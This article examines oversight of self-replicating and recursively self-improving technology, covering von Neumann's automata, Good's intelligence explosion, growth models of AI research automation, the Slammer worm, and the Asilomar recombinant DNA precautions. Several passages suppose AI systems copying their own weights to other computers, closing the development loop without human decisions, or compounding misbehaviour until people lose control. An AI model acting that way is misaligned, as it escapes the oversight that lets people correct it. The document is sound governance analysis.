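# Transparency and oversight of self-replicating and recursively self-improving technology

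## Self-replication and recursive self-improvement defined

Self-replication is the process by which a system makes working copies of itself, which can then copy themselves. Bacteria self-replicate, as do computer worms, which are programs that spread from one machine to another over a network. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which each version of a system helps produce a more capable successor, which then does the same. The main candidate for RSI today is artificial intelligence, because AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Both processes build on their own output, so a small start can have large effects while the people responsible are still working out what happened.

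One of the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference of AI researchers and others in California, calls for strict safety and control measures for AI systems designed to "recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in ways that could quickly increase their quality or quantity. The principle does not specify who should control these systems or how outsiders would find out that one existed.

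Those are questions of transparency and oversight. Transparency concerns who learns what and when, while oversight concerns who can act on that knowledge, for instance by refusing permission or ordering a halt. Either can easily exist without the other. If a company publishes a full account of a new model months after its staff began using it, readers are well informed but it is too late for them to do anything. A regulator with the power to stop a project cannot do so if it doesn't know the project exists.

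### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The theory of machines that copy themselves comes largely from the mathematician John von Neumann. He outlined it in a September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and again in December 1949 in lectures at the University of Illinois, which Arthur Burks edited for von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Von Neumann began with the puzzle that living things make others like themselves, and their descendants have grown more elaborate over long periods, whereas machine tools make things simpler than themselves. A machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it and also the equipment to carry out that description, so each generation of machines should seemingly be a little cruder than the last.

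His way out was to make the description a separate object. Picture a machine afloat in a tank, with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of elementary part drifting around it (girders, switches, contracting "muscles", devices that weld and cut). It carries a description in the form of a chain of parts that works like a punched tape, and it has three working units:

- a constructor, which reads the tape for any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts, using up the tape as it goes;
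- a copier, which duplicates any tape without interpreting it;
- a controller, which sets the other two going in turn.

The machine can reproduce itself when it is given a tape that describes its own constructor, copier and controller. The controller first has the copier duplicate the tape, then has the constructor build a new set of units by following one of the two tapes. Finally, it attaches the other tape to the new machine and separates them from the parent. The offspring has the same units as its parent and the instructions for making another. Von Neumann showed that this argument is not circular, because he had defined the constructor and copier to work on any tape before he introduced the tape that describes them.

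Burks found that if the copier makes only two tapes, the parent ends up without one and cannot reproduce again, which still leaves only one machine that can. If the copier makes three, parent and child both end up with a tape and the population can double. This problem does not arise in the 1948 version, where the parent keeps its original instructions. The number of tapes matters because whether a replicator spreads at all depends on how many working copies each copy leaves behind.

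Heritable change is possible because the tape is used twice, as instructions for the constructor and as an object for the copier to duplicate. A fault in the controller usually stops only that machine from reproducing. An alteration to the tape changes the child's body and is also copied onto the child's tape, so the grandchildren inherit it too. If the altered passage describes one of the three working units, the line probably dies out. But von Neumann also let the tape describe an extra device that plays no part in reproduction, and a change there passes harmlessly to every later generation. In the 1948 lecture he compared the instructions to a gene. The extra device also lets the machine make another product along with its copies; *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such designs, calls a self-reproducing machine that is also a general-purpose factory a "maker-replicator".

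Von Neumann wanted the definition of self-reproduction to require heritable mutation, partly to exclude growing crystals. The review *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) follows him, so it does not apply the term to Langton's loop, a pattern on a simulated grid that replicates itself but lacks heritable mutation. Replication without mutation is enough to create a containment problem, since a computer worm that never changes can still fill a network. Heritable mutation makes oversight harder because the version spreading after a hundred generations may differ from the one inspectors examined at the start.

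None of this amounts to improvement. According to the same review, heritable mutation is necessary for Darwinian evolution towards greater complexity but does not guarantee it, and von Neumann's example contains no source of variation. Von Neumann listed self-reproduction and evolution as separate questions. He set out to prove that a machine could reproduce, but he was more guarded about whether machines could build steadily more efficient machines, since nobody had a clear definition of "efficiency". He did believe that above a critical size, which he guessed to be millions of parts, the building of machines by machines could "become explosive", with each machine making others more capable than itself.

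### Good's argument

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a way for that to happen without waiting for lucky mutations. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Its famous passage, which History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". His optimism depended on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

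Good's premises support the claim that the machine would out-design people, but they do not justify the word "unquestionably". They leave open whether each gain would be as large or as quick as the last, and whether progress is limited by design skill or by materials and time for experiments. On the other hand, Good assumes more than his argument needs, since a machine that was very good at AI research and mediocre at everything else could start the same process.

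Good's scheme also differs from von Neumann's in a way that matters for oversight. A von Neumann machine already holds the full description of its child, whereas in Good's case the parent has to work out the description of its successor, and somebody or something has to judge that the result is better. Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, took up this point in October 2026 in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*. He described RSI as asking an AI to make a better "child" and then asking the child for a child of its own. He added that people might also ask each generation to refine the meaning of "better", in which case descendants a few generations later could be quite unlike the original system. He also took this as a sign of how hard such a process would be to start.

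### Copies that work as researchers

A trained AI model is stored as a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run as many copies of the model as the available chips allow. The weights resemble von Neumann's tape because a computer can either duplicate the file without interpreting it or run it, and any change to the numbers carries over to every later copy. However, the file lacks a constructor. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, observe that copying a computer file relies on an operating system outside the file, and so falls short of von Neumann's standard of a machine that copies itself unaided. This dependence helps oversight, because when software needs somebody else's chips and electricity, the supplier can notice it or cut it off.

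Copying a model doesn't make it more capable, but it increases the amount of work the model can do, and if that work is AI research, it can lead to more capable models. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit, made this case in *When AI starts writing itself*, a 2025 article in Transformer. He estimated that the number of people behind the biggest advances in AI is only in the "double digits". A company whose model matched a top researcher could run thousands or millions of copies in parallel, use the improvements they found to build a better model, and then repeat the process with copies of that model. Davidson conceded that a shortage of computing power was the strongest objection, since the copies need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments.

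In this scenario the company starts the copies, so the model is not strictly self-replicating. It would be if it moved its own weights to another computer and launched itself there. The effect on the pace of research is the same either way.

A small version of the arrangement already exists. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the American AI company Anthropic reports that it gave an open problem in AI safety to a group of agents running on its model Claude. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. The problem was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, and they got much further than two human researchers had in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly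 to models of production size.

### Improvement through a whole development process

Researchers study programs that rewrite their own code, as the phrase "self-improvement" suggests. Zhang and colleagues borrow a classification that starts with bare self-modification, as when a computer virus alters its own code without getting better at anything. The next level is weak recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. Strong RSI requires the method of improvement itself to improve, and they judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached it. They conjecture that a system can sustain strong RSI without human help only if it can simulate its own workings, and they read the evidence as showing that today's language models cannot fully do this.

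That conjecture applies to a formal model of a self-contained program, which an AI company is not. In a company, the recursion runs through the whole development process. Suppose a model writes faster training code, removes bad data and runs a few hundred experiments. Staff review the results and train a new model from scratch, which then takes over the job. The old model has not changed its own weights, and it did not need to simulate itself because it could read the training code, data and test results in files.

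The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, takes this broader view in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. Its definition covers improvements to a system's architecture, training process or code, provided that the improved version then makes further improvements. It expects RSI to build up through gains in models, tools and the software that coordinates agents, and thinks a single breakthrough unlikely. An inspector looking for a program that edits itself could find nothing at such a company. Even the Asilomar wording fits the example awkwardly, since the principle refers to systems designed to self-improve and nobody in the example designed the model for that purpose.

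### From assistant to closed loop

AI research automation is the share of AI development work that AI systems do, with or without human direction. Anthropic describes this share as having grown over its own history. Until 2023 its staff wrote their own code. They then began copying snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. Today's agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last step, "closing the loop", which Anthropic dates "20XX?", models would build and train models themselves.

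Anthropic sketches three ways this could go. One is that the trend stalls, either because more data and computing power don't produce good research judgment or because chips and electricity run short. Even then, existing abilities would spread through the economy. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the trends it measures has slowed so far.

In another scenario, the gains compound as AI systems do most of the development work, while humans decide what to pursue and judge the results. Anthropic believes it is probably heading toward this scenario. It expects the parts of the process that nobody has sped up to limit the overall pace, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law, and says human code review has already become a bottleneck.

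In the remaining scenario, AI systems design and build their successors. Progress depends on the supply of computing power and on how efficiently the systems learn to use it, and people mostly check the work. Anthropic is least sure what happens to safety in this case. Models might find solutions that human researchers have missed, or be wise enough to stop. Or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

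Anthropic sells these models and supplied much of the evidence, which is a reason for caution about where it places itself on the scale. It does concede that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, and that ability accounts for most of the difference between the second and third scenarios.

Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for full autonomy and says that it has not arrived, while the Institute for Security and Technology says that RSI is already emerging inside AI companies. Much of this apparent disagreement is about the definition. A clearer name for the limiting case, in which AI systems design, train and test their successors without human decisions, is a closed loop. RSI can then cover the partly human process that leads up to it. The distinction matters for oversight because, as long as people choose the research directions and sign off on results,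 there are identifiable moments at which somebody can say no. A closed loop has no such moments unless someone builds them in. The sign-offs could become a formality well before the loop closes if AI systems produce work faster than reviewers can understand it.

Outsiders may see little of this. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, often use a model internally before they release it, and sometimes without ever releasing it, a practice called internal deployment. Anthropic's chart of its engineers' output marks internal access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release. Internal deployment matters more to outsiders when the model does AI research than when it mainly drafts letters, because the research produces the next model. Most of the researchers who spoke to Transformer in 2025 thought that companies' best internal models were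 only about one release ahead of the public ones, because investors reward a visible lead. Davidson argued that this might not last, because once internal systems drive most of a company's progress, it may gain more by keeping its best model from rivals than by selling it.

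## Why self-feeding growth is hard to govern

Most regulation starts after an agency learns of a harm. The agency investigates, drafts a rule and enforces it, and for most products the harm is about as large at the end as at the start. But a process that builds on its own output may be many times larger by the time the rule takes effect. How much it grows depends on a few quantities, which are different for copying than for improvement.

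### Copies, generations and delay

Suppose each copy of a replicator produces R new copies on average, where R is the reproduction number. A generation of N copies then leads to an average of R^k × N copies k generations later. Whether the population keeps growing or dies out depends mainly on whether R is above 1. At R = 1.1, a hundred copies become about 11,700 after fifty generations. At R = 0.9, an average of less than one remains. So a measure that lowers R from 1.1 to 0.9 eventually ends the outbreak even if nobody removes the existing copies, while one that lowers R from 3 to 2 only slows the growth.

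Above the threshold, the useful number is the doubling time, T. If people take a time D to notice and act, the population grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) before they act. Because D is in the exponent, doubling the delay squares the growth factor. If one delay allows tenfold growth, a delay twice as long allows hundredfold growth.

One example is the computer worm Slammer, also called Sapphire, which appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 and exploited a weakness in Microsoft's database software. Each infected machine sent the whole worm, in a single 404-byte packet, to random internet addresses without waiting for replies. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second. They logged 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and put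 the true number at 75,000 or more.

The 8.5-second doubling time comes from an estimate that each copy infected about seven machines a minute, or one every 8.5 seconds. If every new copy starts scanning at once, that rate gives a doubling time nearer six seconds (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by seven, is about a tenth of a minute). The published figure may therefore slightly understate the worm's speed, though the difference hardly matters. Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about sixteen doublings, or a little over two minutes at 8.5 seconds each. But growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm's own traffic clogged the network, and the worm took roughly ten minutes to reach 90% of the vulnerable machines.

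Network operators responded quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. But an hour was more than 400 doubling times, and the worm had run out of machines to infect long before then. Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes. In an hour it could double about 1.6 times, roughly a threefold increase, so people who responded after an hour could still protect many machines. Code Red nevertheless infected far more machines in the end, over 359,000, so a faster replicator does not necessarily spread furthest.

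For a worm, R is the rate at which a copy infects other machines multiplied by how long the copy survives. Each copy of Slammer infected another machine every 8.5 seconds, so once it was spreading, defenders could have held R below 1 only by removing a typical copy within that time. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms had to be automatic. Defenders can also lower the infection rate beforehand by patching vulnerable machines. If a worm picks addresses at random, patching half of these machines halves the rate. In July 2002 a researcher found the weakness that Slammer later exploited. Microsoft released a patch before the worm spread, but a great many owners had not installed it.

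### Research that speeds up research

Self-improvement needs a different formula because it compounds the ability to do research. Let C be cumulative research input and A be software capability, roughly how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do. Assume that A = C^r. The returns parameter r is then the number of times capability doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed, so that new input arrives at a rate equal to A. In symbols, dC/dt = C^r. Each doubling of C requires twice as much new research as the doubling before it, but the AI researchers now work 2^r times as fast. The next doubling therefore takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the rest go like this:

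| r | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long as the last | 39 months | 15 years |
| 1.0 | the same time | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | under 2 months | 2.9 years |

When r is above 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time (under four years at r = 1.2). That is impossible, so at least one assumption must fail first, and the dispute is over how much progress happens before then. When r is below 1, progress slows but does not stop, whereas a replicator with R below 1 dies out.

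The formula also leaves out the jump at the moment of automation, when a company can run the huge numbers of AI researchers that Davidson described. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect that jump alone to make progress much faster than today's, even if r is below 1 and progress then gradually slows.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe r directly, since no company has fully automated its research on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers usually estimate it from historical data. If software efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

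Eth and Davidson measure software efficiency by how much computing power a given level of performance requires. Image recognition, for example, needed an eighteenth as much computing power to run in 2017 as in 2012, so its efficiency doubled about every fifteen months. They measure research input by the number of researchers. Looking across several fields, they conclude that software has probably improved faster than research input has grown, which puts r above 1.

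Later estimates are close to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relies mainly on how efficiently a finished model runs, which affects how many AI researchers a given set of chips can support. In its baseline, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research input about 2.4-fold, a ratio of 1.07. The baseline pools four estimates of efficiency. The one that measures the right thing, according to the paper, would give 1.36 by itself, but it comes from a small set of models over a short period.

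A group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculates that r is exactly 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both efficiency and research input triple each year. It also lists other estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research input still tripled, those estimates would put r anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1, so they can't show whether it is above or below 1.

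The estimates of r may also be too high, because computing power grew rapidly over the whole period behind them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that some progress credited to software may have happened only because researchers had more chips each year, in which case r on a fixed stock of chips would be lower. The same paper notes that economists have checked models of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year, far below what an intelligence explosion would involve. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 forecast by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, feared that readers would mistake the formality of such estimates for evidence. That concern seems fair, since the formula is much better for showing what depends on r than for giving dates.

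### Gain, closure, hardness and delay

Full automation is an extreme case. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a model that also covers research in which people still take part. It has four main quantities:

- gain (a), how much a small rise in AI research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way;
- closure (χ), the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next model;
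- hardness (σ), how quickly further progress becomes more difficult as capability rises;
- delay (τ), the time before an improvement comes back as better research ability.

Burtsev combines three of them into a reproduction number for improvements, χa/σ. When this number is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and so on. The effect fades if the number is below 1. The earlier formula is the special case where χa equals 1, which makes hardness 1/r and Burtsev's number r.

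The delay limits how fast an advantage can grow, but does not affect the threshold. However much money and computing power a company adds, its advantage can grow by at most a factor of χa/σ per development cycle. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, it can double every six months at best. The Slammer worm grew by the same arithmetic, but its generations took seconds rather than months.

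For outside observers, the speed of a company's progress is a poor guide to which side of the threshold it is on. In the basic model, more staff and chips speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so a company can advance rapidly while that number stays below 1. Just after the number passes 1, the loop amplifies so slowly that the result looks like ordinary progress.

Burtsev ran the model with different gains. With no feedback, it takes 24 years to reach broadly competent AI and another 72 to reach a much higher level. A moderate gain cuts these to about 13 and 12 years, even though the reproduction number falls back below 1 well before the first milestone. The largest gain cuts them to 4.5 years and less than six months. He chose the gains to illustrate different kinds of behaviour and did not estimate them from data, so the dates mean little, but the finding that feedback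 shortens the later interval far more than the earlier one still holds. A government that waits until the first milestone to prepare for the second might not have enough time.

### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues try to quantify a closely related condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power. The condition is that the product of three things exceeds 1: the return to research (the r of the earlier formula), the response of research effort to more capable AI, and the response of AI capability to more efficient software.

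They set the first at 1. They get about 6.5 for the third, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The second therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

Their estimate of the actual figure is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which makes the product of the three terms a little under 0.6. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

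Some of the errors make 9% too high. The engineers were judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think they very likely overestimated it. Their labour is also only one input to research. And they were surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Other errors make 9% too low. The figure is an average since early 2025, and the latest models may have a larger effect. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. If r were 1.8, which is within the range of published estimates, 9% would already be enough.

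The calculation supports about as much as "not yet, on a rough estimate", and that estimate may be going out of date quickly. In November 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR mentioned informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a twelvefold gain from internal models (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra 2026). Cotra does not relate this gain to the index, so it cannot simply replace the fourfold figure, but it is consistent with the rising trend that Cunningham's group expected.

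### Five problems for governance

Copying and recursion can both leave too little time to respond. If capability doubles every six months and a law takes two years to pass, capability will have grown sixteenfold by the time the law passes. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so the increase is even larger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that a 600-fold rise in research effort over ten years could produce a century of technological progress in that time, even after accounting for later discoveries being harder to make and researchers working in parallel getting in one another's way. In its conservative scenario, research effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

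Slow rulemaking can also leave outdated rules in force. Most proposals for governing AI set thresholds based on hardware, such as requiring safety tests for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Eth and Davidson point out that rapid software progress would make these thresholds obsolete for the leading companies. If software efficiency triples every year, then two years later a model trained just under the limit would match one that would have needed nine times as much computing power when the limit was set.

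Growth is hard to reverse in both self-replicating and self-improving technology, but harder in self-replicating technology. The filters that operators installed against the Slammer worm relieved congestion but didn't clean the infected machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) suggests that if the worm had stopped transmitting after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and some infected machines might never have been found. Living replicators can be worse, since nobody can patch a wild population once a gene drive (an engineered gene that is inherited more often than usual) has spread into it. An AI company, by contrast, can withdraw a model and delete its weights, though it can't make its researchers forget a better training method that the model discovered, or take the method back from a rival who has copied it.

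Risk before public release comes mainly from recursively self-improving technology. A worm isn't spreading while it sits on its author's computer, and a sample in a laboratory freezer is dangerous if it escapes but doesn't become more dangerous in storage. But an AI model that does research has effects while a company is using it internally, and rules on the sale or release of models would miss them. Eth and Davidson conclude that governments would need continuing information about companies' research progress, along with tests of their most powerful internal systems.

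Copies and successors both inherit flaws, but in different ways. Slammer's author made two mistakes in the code that generated random addresses, and every copy had them. These mistakes limited each copy to part of the internet, but different copies started from different points and together covered all of it. The mistakes also made the infected machines harder to count. Because the copies were identical, defenders could recognise them all by the same signature and block them with one filter.

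If a company uses an AI model to help build its successor but trains the successor from scratch, the old model's flaws can reach the new one only through the data, code or tests that the old one helped to produce. Some flaws will not carry over. Those that do may look different in the new model, so an inspector who found a flaw in one generation might not recognise it in the next. The compounding misbehaviour that Anthropic fears could therefore escape people who were looking for it.

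Finally, rivals have an incentive to hurry, which also comes mainly from recursion. If two companies follow the same path and one stays six months behind the other, the leader's proportional advantage in capability shrinks over time when r is below 1, stays fixed when r is exactly 1, and widens when r is above 1. A company that believes r is above 1 therefore has a reason to refuse a pause that it might accept if it believed r was 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about power, warning that small differences in technical skill between AI companies could become very large differences in what they can do.

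Competition also makes it harder to know what to inspect. Burtsev extends his model to several organisations that learn from one another and shows that the group can be above the threshold for self-sustaining growth even when every member is below it. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's. The pair's reproduction number is then 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, but an inspector who examined either company alone would measure 0.7 and conclude that its growth would fade.

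### How separate the problems are

Lack of time explains only some of these problems. If overseers could respond instantly to anything they noticed, there would be few copies to recall, and a flaw they recognised would stop with the first copy. But they still couldn't respond to a model that nobody outside the company knew about, and rivals would still have a reason to hurry. Secrecy before release would remain even if growth were slow. Plenty of companies develop products in private, and self-feeding growth makes that secrecy more dangerous.

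Delay, irreversibility and inherited flaws are better seen as factors that multiply together. The lasting damage from a replicator is roughly the harm each copy does, times the number of copies when people act, times the fraction of the harm they cannot undo. If any one of these is close to zero, the others matter much less. Slammer spread to nearly every vulnerable machine but carried no destructive payload, so most of the harm came from network congestion, which knocked out some cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre. Secrecy adds to the damage by lengthening the delay, and rivalry does so by speeding up growth and giving companies a reason to skimp on checks.

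Adding up the five dangers as if they were independent therefore counts some of the same damage more than once. They should still be treated separately because their remedies differ. A company that is afraid to stop while its competitor carries on could be helped by an agreement between them, but not by a faster alarm, and that agreement would not help against a worm.

### Weak and strong recursion

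Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, argued in November 2026 that much of the alarm confuses "weak recursion" with "strong recursion". In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when ironworkers used iron to make more iron and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, which as far as Ball knows has never happened. METR had just reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. Ball suspected that people were mostly the ones specifying the tasks, and he attributed the gain to weak recursion, limited by how much computing power a company can afford.

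Other writers largely agree with him about the history. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* observes that AI improving AI is not the only positive feedback loop, and Cunningham and colleagues remark that a loose definition of recursive self-improvement would cover almost any technology. Earlier loops did not lead to runaway growth, because ideas became harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has taken an ever-growing research effort. Iron tools helped to make better iron, but they did not supply more metallurgists to do the research.

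AI might accelerate its own development, but Ball's distinction between weak and strong recursion does not capture this. He divides the cases by who is in charge, whereas acceleration depends on the strength of the loop. Burtsev notes that closure can be high even with people heavily involved, provided that they evaluate and use the AI's results efficiently. A fully autonomous loop, by contrast, would slow down if r were below 1. Weak recursion can therefore cause all five problems if the loop is strong enough. Under strong recursion, people also no longer make the decisions, but a regulator who waited for that would fail to act during much of the dangerous period.

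Ball concedes much of this. He thinks weak recursion could bring the fastest rise in AI capabilities so far over the next year or so, and he supports outside evaluators inside the largest companies, disclosure of incidents and safety audits. He also wants laws to keep people in control of AI development. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, which he says would sacrifice medical advances and deprive safety researchers of tools they depend on. The five problems don't require such a ban, but they do suggest that the checks he supports should start before anyone has evidence of strong recursion.

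Cotra, writing before Ball's essay appeared, drew a much more alarming conclusion from the METR report. Capability depends on computing power as well as better algorithms, so if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made the discovery of algorithms two or three times as fast. If that discovery depends equally on experiments and labour, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, she guesses that the figure today is about ten. If acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But her reasoning also suggests why acceleration might slow, since the boost from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace.

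Computing power may be a stronger limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for computing time. Some algorithms also pay off only in very large training runs, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could not exploit them. Amdahl's law sets another limit. If two steps of a process cost the same and AI makes one free, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. The result would be a spurt of growth that ends once the step AI has not improved accounts for most of the cost.

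The replies to these arguments are plausible and largely untested. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to make experiments and training runs need less computing, so that the same chips support more of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that researchers might learn to predict more from small experiments or move to methods that need less computing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a growing supply of chips may have led researchers to algorithms that work only at large scale, and that they might have found other kinds if the supply had not grown. The supply of chips also won't stay fixed, since more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more of them.

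Which side is right matters for oversight as well as for speed. If computing power is the limit, then acceleration depends on data centres, chip orders and power supplies, which outsiders can count, and rules based on hardware will remain somewhat effective. If software can improve quickly without more hardware, most of the evidence of acceleration will be inside the companies.

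## Checks on engineered organisms and molecular machines

Engineered bacteria and gene drives copy themselves, and mirror-image cells would too if anyone built them. An escape may be impossible to reverse, so most of the checks scientists have proposed apply beforehand. Some keep the reproduction number below 1 outside the laboratory, so that any escaped copies die out. Others require researchers to disclose an experiment early enough for someone to object. Biologists tried both kinds in the 1970s, soon after they learned to move genes between species.

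### Recombinant DNA

Researchers using the new technique cut DNA from one organism, joined it to DNA from another, and put the result into a bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli*. The bacterium then copied the foreign genes every time it divided. The genes were often on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, so a laboratory strain might carry a tumour virus's genes or antibiotic resistance into people. Many of the researchers were biochemists, who had less experience of biological hazards than microbiologists did, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*.

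Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already given up a plan to put tumour virus genes into bacteria. Time's *Doomsday* describes his shock on learning that other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of experiment. In April 1974 his committee agreed to ask researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that used animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more drug-resistant. *Science* published their letter that July. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in science and reports that everyone observed it.

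The pause required very little disclosure. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim of full compliance rests mainly on the lack of known breaches. But scientists had little to gain by cheating. Few laboratories could do the work, they depended on one another for materials, and a scientist who broke the pause could not have published the results without admitting it. Scientists could also expect the pause to end, since the letter had called for an international conference to decide what to do next.

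About 150 scientists, together with lawyers and journalists, met for that purpose at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They faced a circular problem that Philippe Kourilsky, one of the participants, described in a remark reproduced in *Trust in Science*: nobody could find out how dangerous the experiments were without doing some. The participants decided that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers, and that the barriers should match the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels:

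- minimal risk, which called for ordinary clinical laboratory practice, such as wearing coats and not eating at the bench;
- low risk, which added restricted access and safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets;
- moderate risk, which added gloves, air pressure lower than outside, and hosts and carriers with an "appreciably impaired" ability to multiply elsewhere;
- high risk, which added air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste, and rigorous testing of the weakened hosts and carriers.

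They wanted to defer some experiments altogether, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make harmful products.

The participants expected biological barriers to limit the spread more than physical ones would. They wanted bacteria that could not survive in nature, and plasmids and viruses that could not move to other hosts. Both were necessary because a dying bacterium can still pass a plasmid to a healthy neighbour. The geneticist Roy Curtiss developed the best-known weakened strain, χ1776, which could not build its cell wall unless the laboratory supplied diaminopimelic acid in the growth medium.

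The limit on volume makes sense because a larger culture is more likely to contain mutants that have lost such a weakness. A dense culture holds about a billion bacteria per millilitre, so ten litres hold about ten trillion. If one cell in a hundred million loses its dependence on the supplied chemical, about 100,000 cells in the culture no longer need it. With two independent weaknesses that each fail at that rate, the expected number of cells that have lost both is 0.001. This calculation assumes that the weaknesses fail independently, but a single mistake can defeat both, as when a technician mislabels a flask and grows the wrong strain.

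In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar scheme into rules for the researchers it funded. They had to describe their experiments and containment to reviewers, and could lose their grants if they broke the rules. Privately funded researchers were exempt, but according to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, they kept submitting their plans for review. The NIH relaxed the rules over the following years, as the Asilomar participants had expected when they asked for strict initial standards and regular reassessment.

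Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree on precautions before an accident, but weaker evidence that the precautions prevented one. If most of the experiments were harmless, laboratories would have had a clean record even without the precautions. The participants admitted that they knew little about how laboratory strains survive in the wild, and that molecular biologists seldom studied this. Their scheme dealt with accidents but did little about deliberate misuse. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that individual scientists organised Asilomar, whereas states agreed the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after the conference.

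### Molecular machines

No molecular machine exists that can feed and copy itself in the open. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria", tougher than real ones, could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the grey goo problem. The proposed checks are all designs or calculations, and nobody has had a machine to test them on.

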